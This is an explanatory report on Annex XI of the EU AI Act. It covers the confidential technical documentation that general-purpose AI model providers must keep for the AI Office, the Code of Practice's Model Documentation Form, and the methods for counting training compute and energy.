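# Annex XI of the EU AI Act: the technical documentation that general-purpose AI providers owe the AI Office

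## How Annex XI came about and what it requires (2021 to 2024)

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists what the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, must include in the model's technical documentation. The documentation covers the model's size, its training data, the computing power and energy used to make it and, for the most capable models, how the developer tested it. The developer keeps the documentation private and gives it to regulators when they ask.

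### Models, providers and the AI Office

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, lawmakers distinguished models from AI systems for legal certainty. In a chatbot, for example, the model is the trained network, while the system also includes the web page, filters and memory.

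The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. Companies outside the Union count too, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Besides selling access to a model, a provider can place it on the market by building it into its own product and offering that product, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The document makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that builds an AI system on a model, whether its own or someone else's, is a downstream provider.

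The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of models. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. Each member state has its own regulators, the national competent authorities, which deal mainly with AI systems. Amendments of July 2026 (available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) moved part of that work to the AI Office, giving it sole charge of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

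Providers of a smaller class of models, those with systemic risk, have extra duties. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. According to a question-and-answer document from the European Commission, the Commission can adjust this threshold, add others, and designate further models based on criteria such as evaluation results, number of users and access to tools.

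### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal classified AI systems by their use, put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Its Annex IV listed the technical documentation required for high-risk systems, and some of its phrases reappear in Annex XI.

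The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, made the first attempt to fill the gap. In May 2022 its French presidency circulated the *French compromise proposal* (2022), which added a Title IA on "general purpose AI systems". The title still covered systems, and it defined them by whether the provider intended them to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering or translation. The Council kept a similar title in the negotiating position it adopted in December 2022.

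Parliament shifted the rules from AI systems to the models. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), an April draft by Parliament's negotiators, added a recital on "foundational models", which developers optimise for "generality and versatility of output". Before the plenary vote, Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and the Council's drafts.

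The European Parliament adopted its amendments, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), in plenary on 14 June. Their Article 28b would have required providers of foundation models to draw up extensive technical documentation and keep it available to national authorities for ten years. Providers would also have had to register each model in a public EU database and describe the computing power and training time used. The final Act instead puts computing power and training time in the confidential documentation.

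France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, which were nearly dropped from the law. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 6 December 2023 and settled the point within the first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, which reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The three governments still gained something, since a voluntary code became one way to show compliance with the binding duties. According to European Sources Online, negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

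By then the term "foundation model" had become "general-purpose AI model", and the list of contents had become Annex XI. The general description that opens the list has the same wording today as in the *Annex XI* (2024) that went to the Council that May.

### A file that regulators see only if they ask

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to draw up the technical documentation and keep it up to date, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 53*). The documentation must cover the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and include at least the information in Annex XI. Providers must give it to the AI Office and the national competent authorities "upon request".

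Providers do not file the documentation by default. They must have it ready, and the AI Office sees it only on request. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This spares officials paperwork they might never read and spares companies the risk of leaks. But if nobody requests a file, it can be thin, out of date or missing without anyone outside the company knowing. The Commission can also demand information under Article 91 and fine providers that do not comply.

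### Section 1: what every provider records

Section 1 of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* applies to all providers of general-purpose models except those that the open-source exemption covers. Its two points require a general description of the model and a detailed description of how the provider made it.

The general description starts with point 1(a), which covers the tasks the provider intends the model to perform and the kinds of AI system it can go into. A regulator can compare this with the company's advertising, or with a product that someone else has built using the model. If a recruitment tool runs on a model whose provider never meant it for judging people, the documentation will show the mismatch. Point 1(b) covers the acceptable use policies. An official investigating a harmful use can check these to see whether the customer broke the provider's rules or the provider had no rule against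 it.

Point 1(c) requires the date of release and the methods of distribution. The date determines which deadline applies to the model. The method of distribution matters if the AI Office wants a model taken off the market, because a provider can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that users have downloaded.

Point 1(d) requires the provider to state the model's architecture and its number of parameters, the values set during training. An engineer can use the parameter count and the amount of training data to roughly estimate the training compute and check whether the provider's figure is plausible. Point 1(e) covers the modality (text or images, for example) and format of inputs and outputs, which helps a regulator see which other rules apply. For example, Article 50 of the Act sets marking duties for systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text.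 The last item, 1(f), is the licence, which an official needs to judge a claim to the open-source exemption.

Point 2 requires more detail. Item 2(a) covers the technical means, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools, that a downstream provider needs to build the model into a system. If a downstream provider complains that it could not integrate a model safely, the AI Office can compare this part of the file with what that provider received.

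Item 2(b) covers the design of the model and its training, including the methods, the key design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", and what the model "is designed to optimise for". It is the only item in Section 1 that requires providers to give reasons, and probably the most useful one to someone investigating a model's behaviour. If a model flatters its users, for example, an official could check here whether the developer trained it on users' approval. The item also includes "the relevance of the different parameters", a phrase from the old Annex IV that makes much more sense for a credit-scoring formula with a few dozen inputs than for a network with hundreds of billions of parameters.

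The longest item, 2(c), concerns the data for training, testing and validation. The provider describes the data's type and provenance, how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, the number of data points and their main characteristics, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The AI Office can check this description against the summary of training content that the provider must publish and against the provider's copyright policy, under which the provider must respect authors' and publishers' opt-outs from text and data mining.

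Item 2(d) requires the computational resources used in training, "e.g. number of floating point operations", and the training time. The number of operations may be the most consequential figure in the documentation, because it determines whether a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, the AI Office would have good reason to check how the provider counted.

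Item 2(e) requires the provider to give the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A regulator could use this figure to compare models or to track one company's consumption across releases. But the wording leaves open whether the figure covers energy used to answer users as well as energy used in training. Also, a provider that does not know the consumption may base the figure on the computational resources it used, in which case the figure largely repeats item 2(d) in different units.

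Section 1 has no item for evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) names them as part of the documentation.

### Section 2: additions for models with systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk add three descriptions. The first covers their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. They are to use public protocols and tools where available, or otherwise other methods. The AI Office can have someone rerun a public benchmark, but if a company used its own test, officials have to obtain that test or accept the score without checking it.

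The second description covers adversarial testing ("red teaming"), in which people inside or outside the company try to make the model misbehave. It also covers adaptations of the model, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and alignment (training towards the behaviour the developer wants). A regulator could use a detailed description to find out whether the testers attacked the released version or an earlier one.

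The third item is the system architecture, meaning how software components "build or feed into each other". This wording also comes from Annex IV and fits a finished system better than a bare model. It is still useful because an official can see from the architecture whether a provider is relying on a safeguard trained into the model or on a separate filter. A trained safeguard stays part of the model wherever it is used, while a filter protects only those who use the model through it.

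### How much detail is enough

The words "at least" make the list a minimum, so a provider cannot assume that a file with every item filled in is complete, and the AI Office has an argument for asking for more. Section 1 also applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The sensible reading is that every item must be there but the depth varies, so a small translation model needs a few pages and a frontier model a great many. A provider could try to read the phrase as permission to leave items out. It refers to the size of the model, so a start-up with a very large model gets no relief from it. Since 2024, the Act has let small and medium-sized companies simplify their documentation for high-risk AI systems. The amendments of July 2026 extended that relief to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-cap enterprises", but added no similar relief for Annex XI.

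The qualifier "where applicable" removes more from the requirements. Under item 2(c), a provider need not describe something it never had, such as a separate validation set. In Section 2, the phrase applies to the items on adversarial testing and system architecture but not to the item on evaluation, so every provider of a model with systemic risk must complete that item. Such a provider cannot avoid the adversarial testing item by skipping the tests, because Article 55 separately requires it to conduct and document them.

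### What customers and the public receive

Article 53 creates two other documents alongside the confidential file.

| Document | Who receives it | How | Main contents | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI) | AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request | Design, data, compute, energy; evaluations and adversarial testing for models with systemic risk | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
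| Information for downstream providers (Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build the model into an AI system | The provider makes it available to them | Uses, integration, size, input and output limits, type and provenance of data | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Everyone | Published | Content used for training, on the AI Office's template | No |

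*Recital 101* mostly explains the middle row. Downstream providers need a good understanding of a model to build on it and to meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII* therefore includes practical details that Annex XI lacks, such as software versions, interaction with outside hardware and software, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. It leaves out the design rationale, number of data points, bias checks, compute and energy.

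Both annexes include the architecture and the number of parameters, which many companies treat as secrets. Under Article 53, the duty towards downstream providers is "without prejudice" to the protection of trade secrets, so a company has some ground for withholding a detail from its customers. The duty towards the AI Office has no such reservation, so officials receive these details even when they are trade secrets, and must keep them confidential.

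### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts some providers of open-source models from the Annex XI and Annex XII documentation. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and use. A model with downloadable weights does not qualify if its licence forbids modification or redistribution. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

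Publishing an open-source model reveals only part of the information that the exemption lets its provider leave undocumented. Anyone can inspect the weights and count the parameters, but the provider does not have to tell anyone the training compute, the energy consumption or the reasons behind the design. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, but these are usually identified by their training compute, which an exempt provider has no duty to record under Annex XI. The AI Office can still rely on the provider's general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3).

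### Showing compliance, and changing the list

A provider can show that it meets these duties in three ways under Article 53(4). It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. It can follow such a standard, a technical norm that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, which brings a legal presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers. Or it can demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of its own, which the Commission then assesses. Following a code brings no presumption of conformity, as the lawmakers stated in the recitals to the July 2026 amendments. The existing code, the Code of Practice of July 2025, contains a ready-made form for Section 1.

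The Commission can also change the duty without a new law by adopting delegated acts, which are binding rules made under powers the Act gives it. Article 53(5) lets it set methods for measurement and calculation, in particular for compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII as the technology develops. Both powers last for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke the powers at any time. Either can also block a particular act within three months of being notified of it, and can extend that period by another three months.

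### When the duties apply

The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the documentation duty. They amend Articles 50 and 56 but nothing between them, and among the annexes they change only I and VIII and add a new Annex XIV. The closest change is in Article 56(6), under which the Commission now assesses whether a code of practice is adequate but no longer approves it by an implementing act, although Article 53(4) still contains the words "approved code of practice".

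The dates for general-purpose models also did not change. Providers have owed the documentation since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). *Article 111* of the EU AI Act gives providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of a model released in June 2025 may therefore still lawfully have no Annex XI file in December 2026.

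## How the Code of Practice turned the annex into a form (November 2024 to July 2025)

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gave providers a Model Documentation Form, which combines in one document the items listed in Section 1 of Annex XI and in Annex XII. The documentation duty took effect three weeks later.

### From a table to a form

The AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to write the Code. It gave them organisational support and legal advice. Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist, and Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, wrote the Transparency Chapter, which contains the form. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

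*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, November 2024) set out the documentation as a table. It restated each item of the two annexes in a few sentences, with one column of ticks for officials and another for downstream providers. The last row covered the testing process and its results, so a provider that had not tested its model would have had to say so.

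The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which followed on 19 December, was much more demanding. It would have required providers to name the organisations that managed their data annotators and give the number and location of those workers. Providers would also have had to list the names their web crawlers use to identify themselves and state the share of the data that came from each source. The testing row now covered "all tests and test results".

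*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) replaced the table with a form. It added a separate column for national authorities and dropped the general testing row, along with much of the second draft's detail about data. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani), came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. It shortened the time for which providers must keep old records and added less precise versions of several figures for national authorities. It also replaced a promise to answer customers' questions "in a timely manner" with a deadline.

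### What a signatory promises

Measure 1.1 requires the provider to have the documentation ready when it places the model on the market. The provider may use the form or keep the same information in another layout. It must update the documentation when something relevant changes, including when it releases a new version of the same model. It must also keep the old versions until ten years after the model reached the market, so an official looking into an old incident can ask for the documentation as it stood at the time. In the third draft, the ten years ran from the model's withdrawal, so the provider of a model that stayed on sale for five years would have had to keep records until fifteen years after release instead of ten.

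Measure 1.2 requires signatories to publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. The chapter encourages signatories to publish some or all of the documentation too, but it requires them to publish only the contact details. Someone who is neither an official nor a customer can therefore check compliance only with that requirement.

Signatories give downstream providers their part of the documentation without being asked. A downstream provider can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the Act. The signatory must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, but may still protect its trade secrets. The AI Office sets a deadline in each of its own requests.

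The chapter's introductory note also limits the AI Office's requests. Each must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the AI Office's tasks at that moment, or for a national authority's supervisory tasks. A signatory could use this rule to resist a routine request for the whole file. But in Measure 1.2, Oliver and Bommasani reduced the test for the AI Office's own tasks to "necessary" and extended it to "any additional information", so the stricter wording remains only in the introductory note and at the top of the form. A voluntary code also probably could not narrow the Commission's power under Article 91 of the Act.

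Measure 1.3, the shortest, requires signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations. It encourages them to follow established technical standards but does not require an outside audit or a named person responsible for the contents.

### Three readers

Each row of the *Model Documentation Form* has three boxes on the right, for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. A cross in a box means the information is intended for that reader. Some figures have separate rows for different levels of precision.

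The provider records the model's total parameter count for the AI Office to at least two significant figures. The form's own example is 7.3×10^10, or 73 billion, which gives the AI Office the model's size to within about one per cent. For customers and national authorities, the provider ticks one of eight ranges, in this case "50B—100B". The top range is anything above one trillion, so customers and authorities learn very little about the size of the largest models.

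The table below shows how some of the rows differ, using the example of a model with 73 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Row | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 7.3×10^10 | 50B—100B | 50B—100B |
| Size of training data | 1.4×10^13 tokens | 1×10^13 tokens | Not included |
| Maximum input size | Included | Not included | Included |
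| Reasons for training choices | Included | Included | Not included |
| How the data was cleaned and processed | Included | Included | Included |
| Technical means of integration | Not included | Not included | Included |

The rounding probably reflects a fear of leaks, since companies guard these numbers and exact figures could otherwise go to authorities in 27 member states. It also does little to hinder national authorities, because they mostly examine finished AI systems, for which the exact size of the model seldom matters. Still, Article 53(1)(a) makes no distinction between the AI Office and national authorities, and the Act's trade secret reservation, which could justify giving customers only a range, does not apply to disclosures to officials.

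### The shorter blocks

The form opens with general information: the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, and evidence of its authenticity, such as a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone alters the file. Only officials receive the authenticity evidence, although it would be most useful to a company that downloads the model from someone else's website. The provider also gives the date the model was first released anywhere and the date it was released on the Union market. If the provider built the model by modifying another, it names the original. The Code limits a modifier's commitments to the modification, so an official may also need the original provider's documentation.

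In the block on model properties, the provider describes the architecture (20 words recommended) and the main design choices, with reasons (100 words recommended). An official would learn almost nothing from the form's example, "A transformer architecture", since nearly all large language models are transformers. The first draft required the number and types of layers, and the first two drafts required the number of parameters that are active when the model runs. The final form has no row for active parameters, though they can be a small fraction of the total in a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

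The next block covers distribution and licences. Providers give officials a list of the channels through which the model is available in the Union and the level of access each one gives, such as the weights themselves or only answers from a server. They also give officials a link to the licence, but tell customers only its type.

Under "Use", the provider links to its acceptable use policy or states that it has none. The first two drafts had an appendix on what such a policy must contain, including criteria for closing a user's account, but the final text sets no such requirements. The provider then describes either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, whereas the annex requires the intended tasks. If a provider lists only prohibited uses and recruitment is not among them, an official looking into a recruitment tool cannot tell from the form whether the provider intended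 the model for judging people. The provider can similarly list either the kinds of AI system that can contain the model or the kinds that should not.

The block on the training process has two rows, both for officials only. In the first, the provider describes the main stages of training, its key assumptions and what the model "is designed to optimise for" (400 words recommended). In the second, it explains how and why it made the key choices (200 words). The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences. That description would fit many chatbots, and a provider that gave no more detail would tell an investigator little.

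### Training data

The block on data is the longest in the form. Its five free-text answers have a combined recommended length of 1,400 words, nearly half the form's total.

The provider first ticks the types of data (text, images, audio, video or other) and then where the data came from, choosing from six categories: web crawling, private datasets obtained from third parties, user data, publicly available datasets, synthetic data that the provider created or had created, and data collected through other means. For definitions, the form refers to the template for the public summary of training content, which did not yet exist when the Code came out. Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) dates the template to 24 July 2025. All three readers see which boxes are ticked, but not how much of the data each category accounts for. A provider that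 trained almost entirely on web pages, with a few customer conversations added, ticks the same two boxes as one that did the reverse. The second draft would have distinguished them because it required providers to state the shares.

Officials can learn more from the next row, which covers how the provider obtained and selected the data. The provider has about 300 words to describe its methods, the resources it used for annotation, and the models and methods that generated any synthetic data. The details on synthetic data can reveal that a company trained its model on the output of a competitor's model. For data from third parties, the provider also explains how it acquired the rights, unless the public summary already covers this. A company that has licensed archives from dozens of publishers has little room to explain this within the word limit.

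Providers report the number of data points separately for training, testing and validation data. They give the AI Office at least two significant figures and national authorities at least one. Rounded to one significant figure, the 14 trillion tokens in the example above become 1×10^13, which could stand for anything from 9.5 to 15 trillion. The provider chooses and defines the unit, which can be tokens or documents for text, and images, frames or hours for other material. Because providers can choose different units, and two models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, even the AI Office can compare companies only roughly.

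A row on scope and main characteristics, again for officials only, covers subject areas, geography, languages and types of media. If a provider mentions that the data contained little Maltese, for instance, that could help explain why the model performs badly in the language.

Under curation, the provider describes how it turned raw material into training data through cleaning (such as removing advertisements), normalisation (such as splitting text into tokens) and augmentation (such as translating sentences into another language and back to produce variants). This is the only free-text answer about data that customers also receive, because Annex XII includes curation among the data items owed to them.

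The row on unsuitable sources has a recommended length of 400 words. In it, the provider describes any methods it used to detect illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that would be unlawful to process. The second draft also listed copyrighted material here. The final row does not name it, and the Code has a separate chapter on copyright. The bias row, with a recommended 200 words, covers any methods for addressing identifiable biases in the training data. Both rows include the words "if any", so a provider that used no such methods can complete the form by saying so, which gives officials a written record of the fact.

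### Where the form falls short of the law

Like Section 1 of the annex, the final form leaves out the evaluation results that Article 53(1)(a) requires. A provider of a model without systemic risk can therefore fill in every row without reporting any test scores.

The omission was deliberate, since the first two drafts included such a row and cited Article 53(1)(a) beside it. Oliver and Bommasani describe the final chapter as covering the duties "concerning Annex XI, Section 1, and Annex XII". That scope explains the missing row, but it does not settle whether providers must document evaluation results, because the Act names those results separately and treats the annex's list as a minimum.

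A smaller mismatch concerns the technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools. Annex XI, point 2(a), requires them in the documentation for officials, and the first two drafts marked them for both officials and downstream providers. The final form marks them only for downstream providers. This matters little in practice, because the provider has to write the instructions for its customers anyway and can quickly forward them. Missing evaluation results matter more, because officials may have nothing else to check a provider's claims about its model against.

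Several rows of the form also call for only a "general description", whereas point 2 of the annex calls for a "detailed description". The form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, which is plenty for a small translation model but very little for a frontier model.

A provider can fairly argue that a completed form is enough, because it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company for relying on a form the Commission had accepted. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, found the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, including for documentation under both sections of Annex XI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

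The Code states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and Measure 1.1 requires "at least" the information in the form. The stronger reading is therefore that a form without evaluation results leaves part of Article 53(1)(a) unmet. The AI Office would probably ask for the results before treating their absence as a breach, but a careful provider will attach them from the start, since it almost certainly has them.

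### The record for models with systemic risk

Section 2 of the annex, which applies only to models with systemic risk, was still part of the form in the third draft. The final Code moved it to Measure 10.1 of a separate chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations with their results, and the safety mitigations. The AI Office can request these descriptions, which signatories keep for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

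The four descriptions cover most of Section 2 and go beyond it by describing the architecture in detail, which makes up for the form's 20 words on the subject. The annex also requires a description of adversarial testing and of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, but Measure 10.1 names neither. Adversarial testing fits under evaluations, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests fits under safety mitigations. Fine-tuning for another purpose, such as better programming, fits under neither, though the provider would mention it in the form's block on training. The measure also covers only evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter", meaning tests for systemic risk, so an ordinary benchmark of translation quality could fall outside it.

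Signatories also keep track of their main decisions on systemic risk and their reasons for choosing particular safety methods. They need not collect this material in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

The Safety and Security Model Report is a separate document that signatories send without being asked. Under Measure 7.7, they must give it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. They may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim version without delay. For their most capable models, signatories send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

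Providers describe the model in the record required by Measure 10.1 and make the case for releasing it in the report. The Code of Practice requires the report to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. The provider must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can read these samples to judge whether the score means what the company thinks it means.

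For the most advanced models, the AI Office therefore has, on the day of release, much of the information that Section 2 requires. The report has to describe the architecture, training method and data only at a high level. It does not have to give the exact number of parameters, the size of the training data or the checks for bias, so the AI Office still has to request these.

### Who signed

By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs.

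Meta is the most prominent company not to sign the Code. It announced its decision in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it is committed to the record under Measure 10.1 and to the model report, but not to the form.

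Providers that have not signed the Transparency Chapter owe the same documentation as signatories. They must show by "alternative adequate means" that they have met the duty. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. These providers can still fill in the Code's form, but they cannot rely on adherence to the Code and must show item by item that their answers satisfy the Act.

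## How compute and energy are counted, and what providers disclose (July 2025 to July 2026)

Annex XI requires providers to document the computation and time used in training (point 2(d)) and the model's energy consumption (point 2(e)). The Commission can prescribe how to measure these quantities but has not done so. Each provider therefore chooses its own method and describes it in the documentation.

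### The rows for compute and energy

Only officials receive these figures. In the *Model Documentation Form*, the provider first reports training time, stating which period it covers, because "training" can mean the main run alone or include later fine-tuning. It gives the AI Office the length in calendar days and, for each type of chip, in hardware days (the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran). National authorities learn only which of four ranges the length falls into, from less than one month to more than six months.

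The provider reports training compute to at least two significant figures for the AI Office and to the order of magnitude for national authorities. The form doesn't specify whether to report 6.3×10^24 FLOP as 10^24 or round it up to 10^25. A national authority may therefore be unable to tell whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

Providers report training energy in megawatt-hours (MWh), again to at least two significant figures, but unlike with compute, both kinds of official receive the same number. This partly undoes the rounding of compute, because an official who knows the energy and the type of chip can roughly estimate the compute.

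A provider that rents its chips from a cloud company may not know how much power they drew. If it cannot estimate the energy because a compute or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, it can enter "N/A" and name the type of information it lacks. The annex itself has no such option, but it allows an estimate based on compute. Chip makers publish the maximum power of their products, so a rough figure is nearly always possible, and the AI Office would have good reason to question an "N/A" from a large company.

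### Which computation counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They explain how to count compute when applying thresholds, and a provider that has done this count will probably use the same figure in the form.

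One compute threshold helps decide whether a company owes any documentation. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

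For most models, training compute means the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For models with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model belongs in that class, the Commission uses a cumulative total that also includes compute used for other work to improve the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the cumulative total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red teaming |
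| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Training a "parent" model from which this one learns by distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it |

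A provider just below the threshold for systemic risk can therefore have two legitimate totals for its training compute. If it used 7×10^24 FLOP to update the parameters and 2×10^24 FLOP to generate private training data, the total could be either 7×10^24 or 9×10^24 FLOP. An official would need the provider's description of its method to know which total the form contains.

The exclusion for distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, could matter more. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5×10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a smaller model with 2×10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate those answers, but not the 5×10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. This exclusion makes the Commission's count easier to apply, since a company may not know how much compute went into someone else's parent model.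 But it also makes the total a less reliable guide to what the smaller model can do.

Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, provided they document their assumptions and uncertainties. A reported 9×10^24 FLOP could therefore mean an actual value anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 11.7×10^24, on either side of the threshold. The form gives the estimate to two significant figures, which can make it look more precise than it is.

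### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission describes a method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture. With the hardware method, the provider multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed they actually achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak speed of 3×10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, slightly above the threshold for a general-purpose model. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 8.6×10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

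With the architecture method, the provider counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many large language models there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token: about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The amount of data matters as much as the size of the model. In the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, while training one with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3×10^23 FLOP.

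The approximation works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters but only 40 billion are active for each token, an official who put the total into the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 25. The form omits the number of active parameters, so the AI Office would have to check the compute of such a model against the hardware days or ask for more information.

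### When a modifier owes documentation

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. The European Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Above that, the company must document its modification. The Commission observed in 2025 that few modifications reached this threshold, but expected the number to grow.

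The limit depends on the original model's training compute, which the modifier may not know. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the limit is one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this figure owes documentation once its modification takes more than 2×10^24 FLOP. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the figure owes documentation above about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a limit sixty times lower. Under the Code, customers receive neither the training compute nor the number of training tokens, so a modifier that wants to avoid the documentation duty has a reason to ask the original provider for them.

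### From compute to energy: a worked example

In this invented example, a provider trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. For every kilowatt-hour the computers use, the data centre uses another 0.2 for cooling and other overheads, so the provider multiplies the computers' energy use by 1.2.

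| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) | 6.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Chip time | 6.3×10^24 ÷ (4×10^14) ÷ 3,600 | 4.375 million chip-hours |
| Energy, counting only the chips | 4.375 million × 0.7 kW × 1.2 | 3.7×10^3 MWh |
| Energy, counting the whole servers | 4.375 million × 1.3 kW × 1.2 | 6.8×10^3 MWh |

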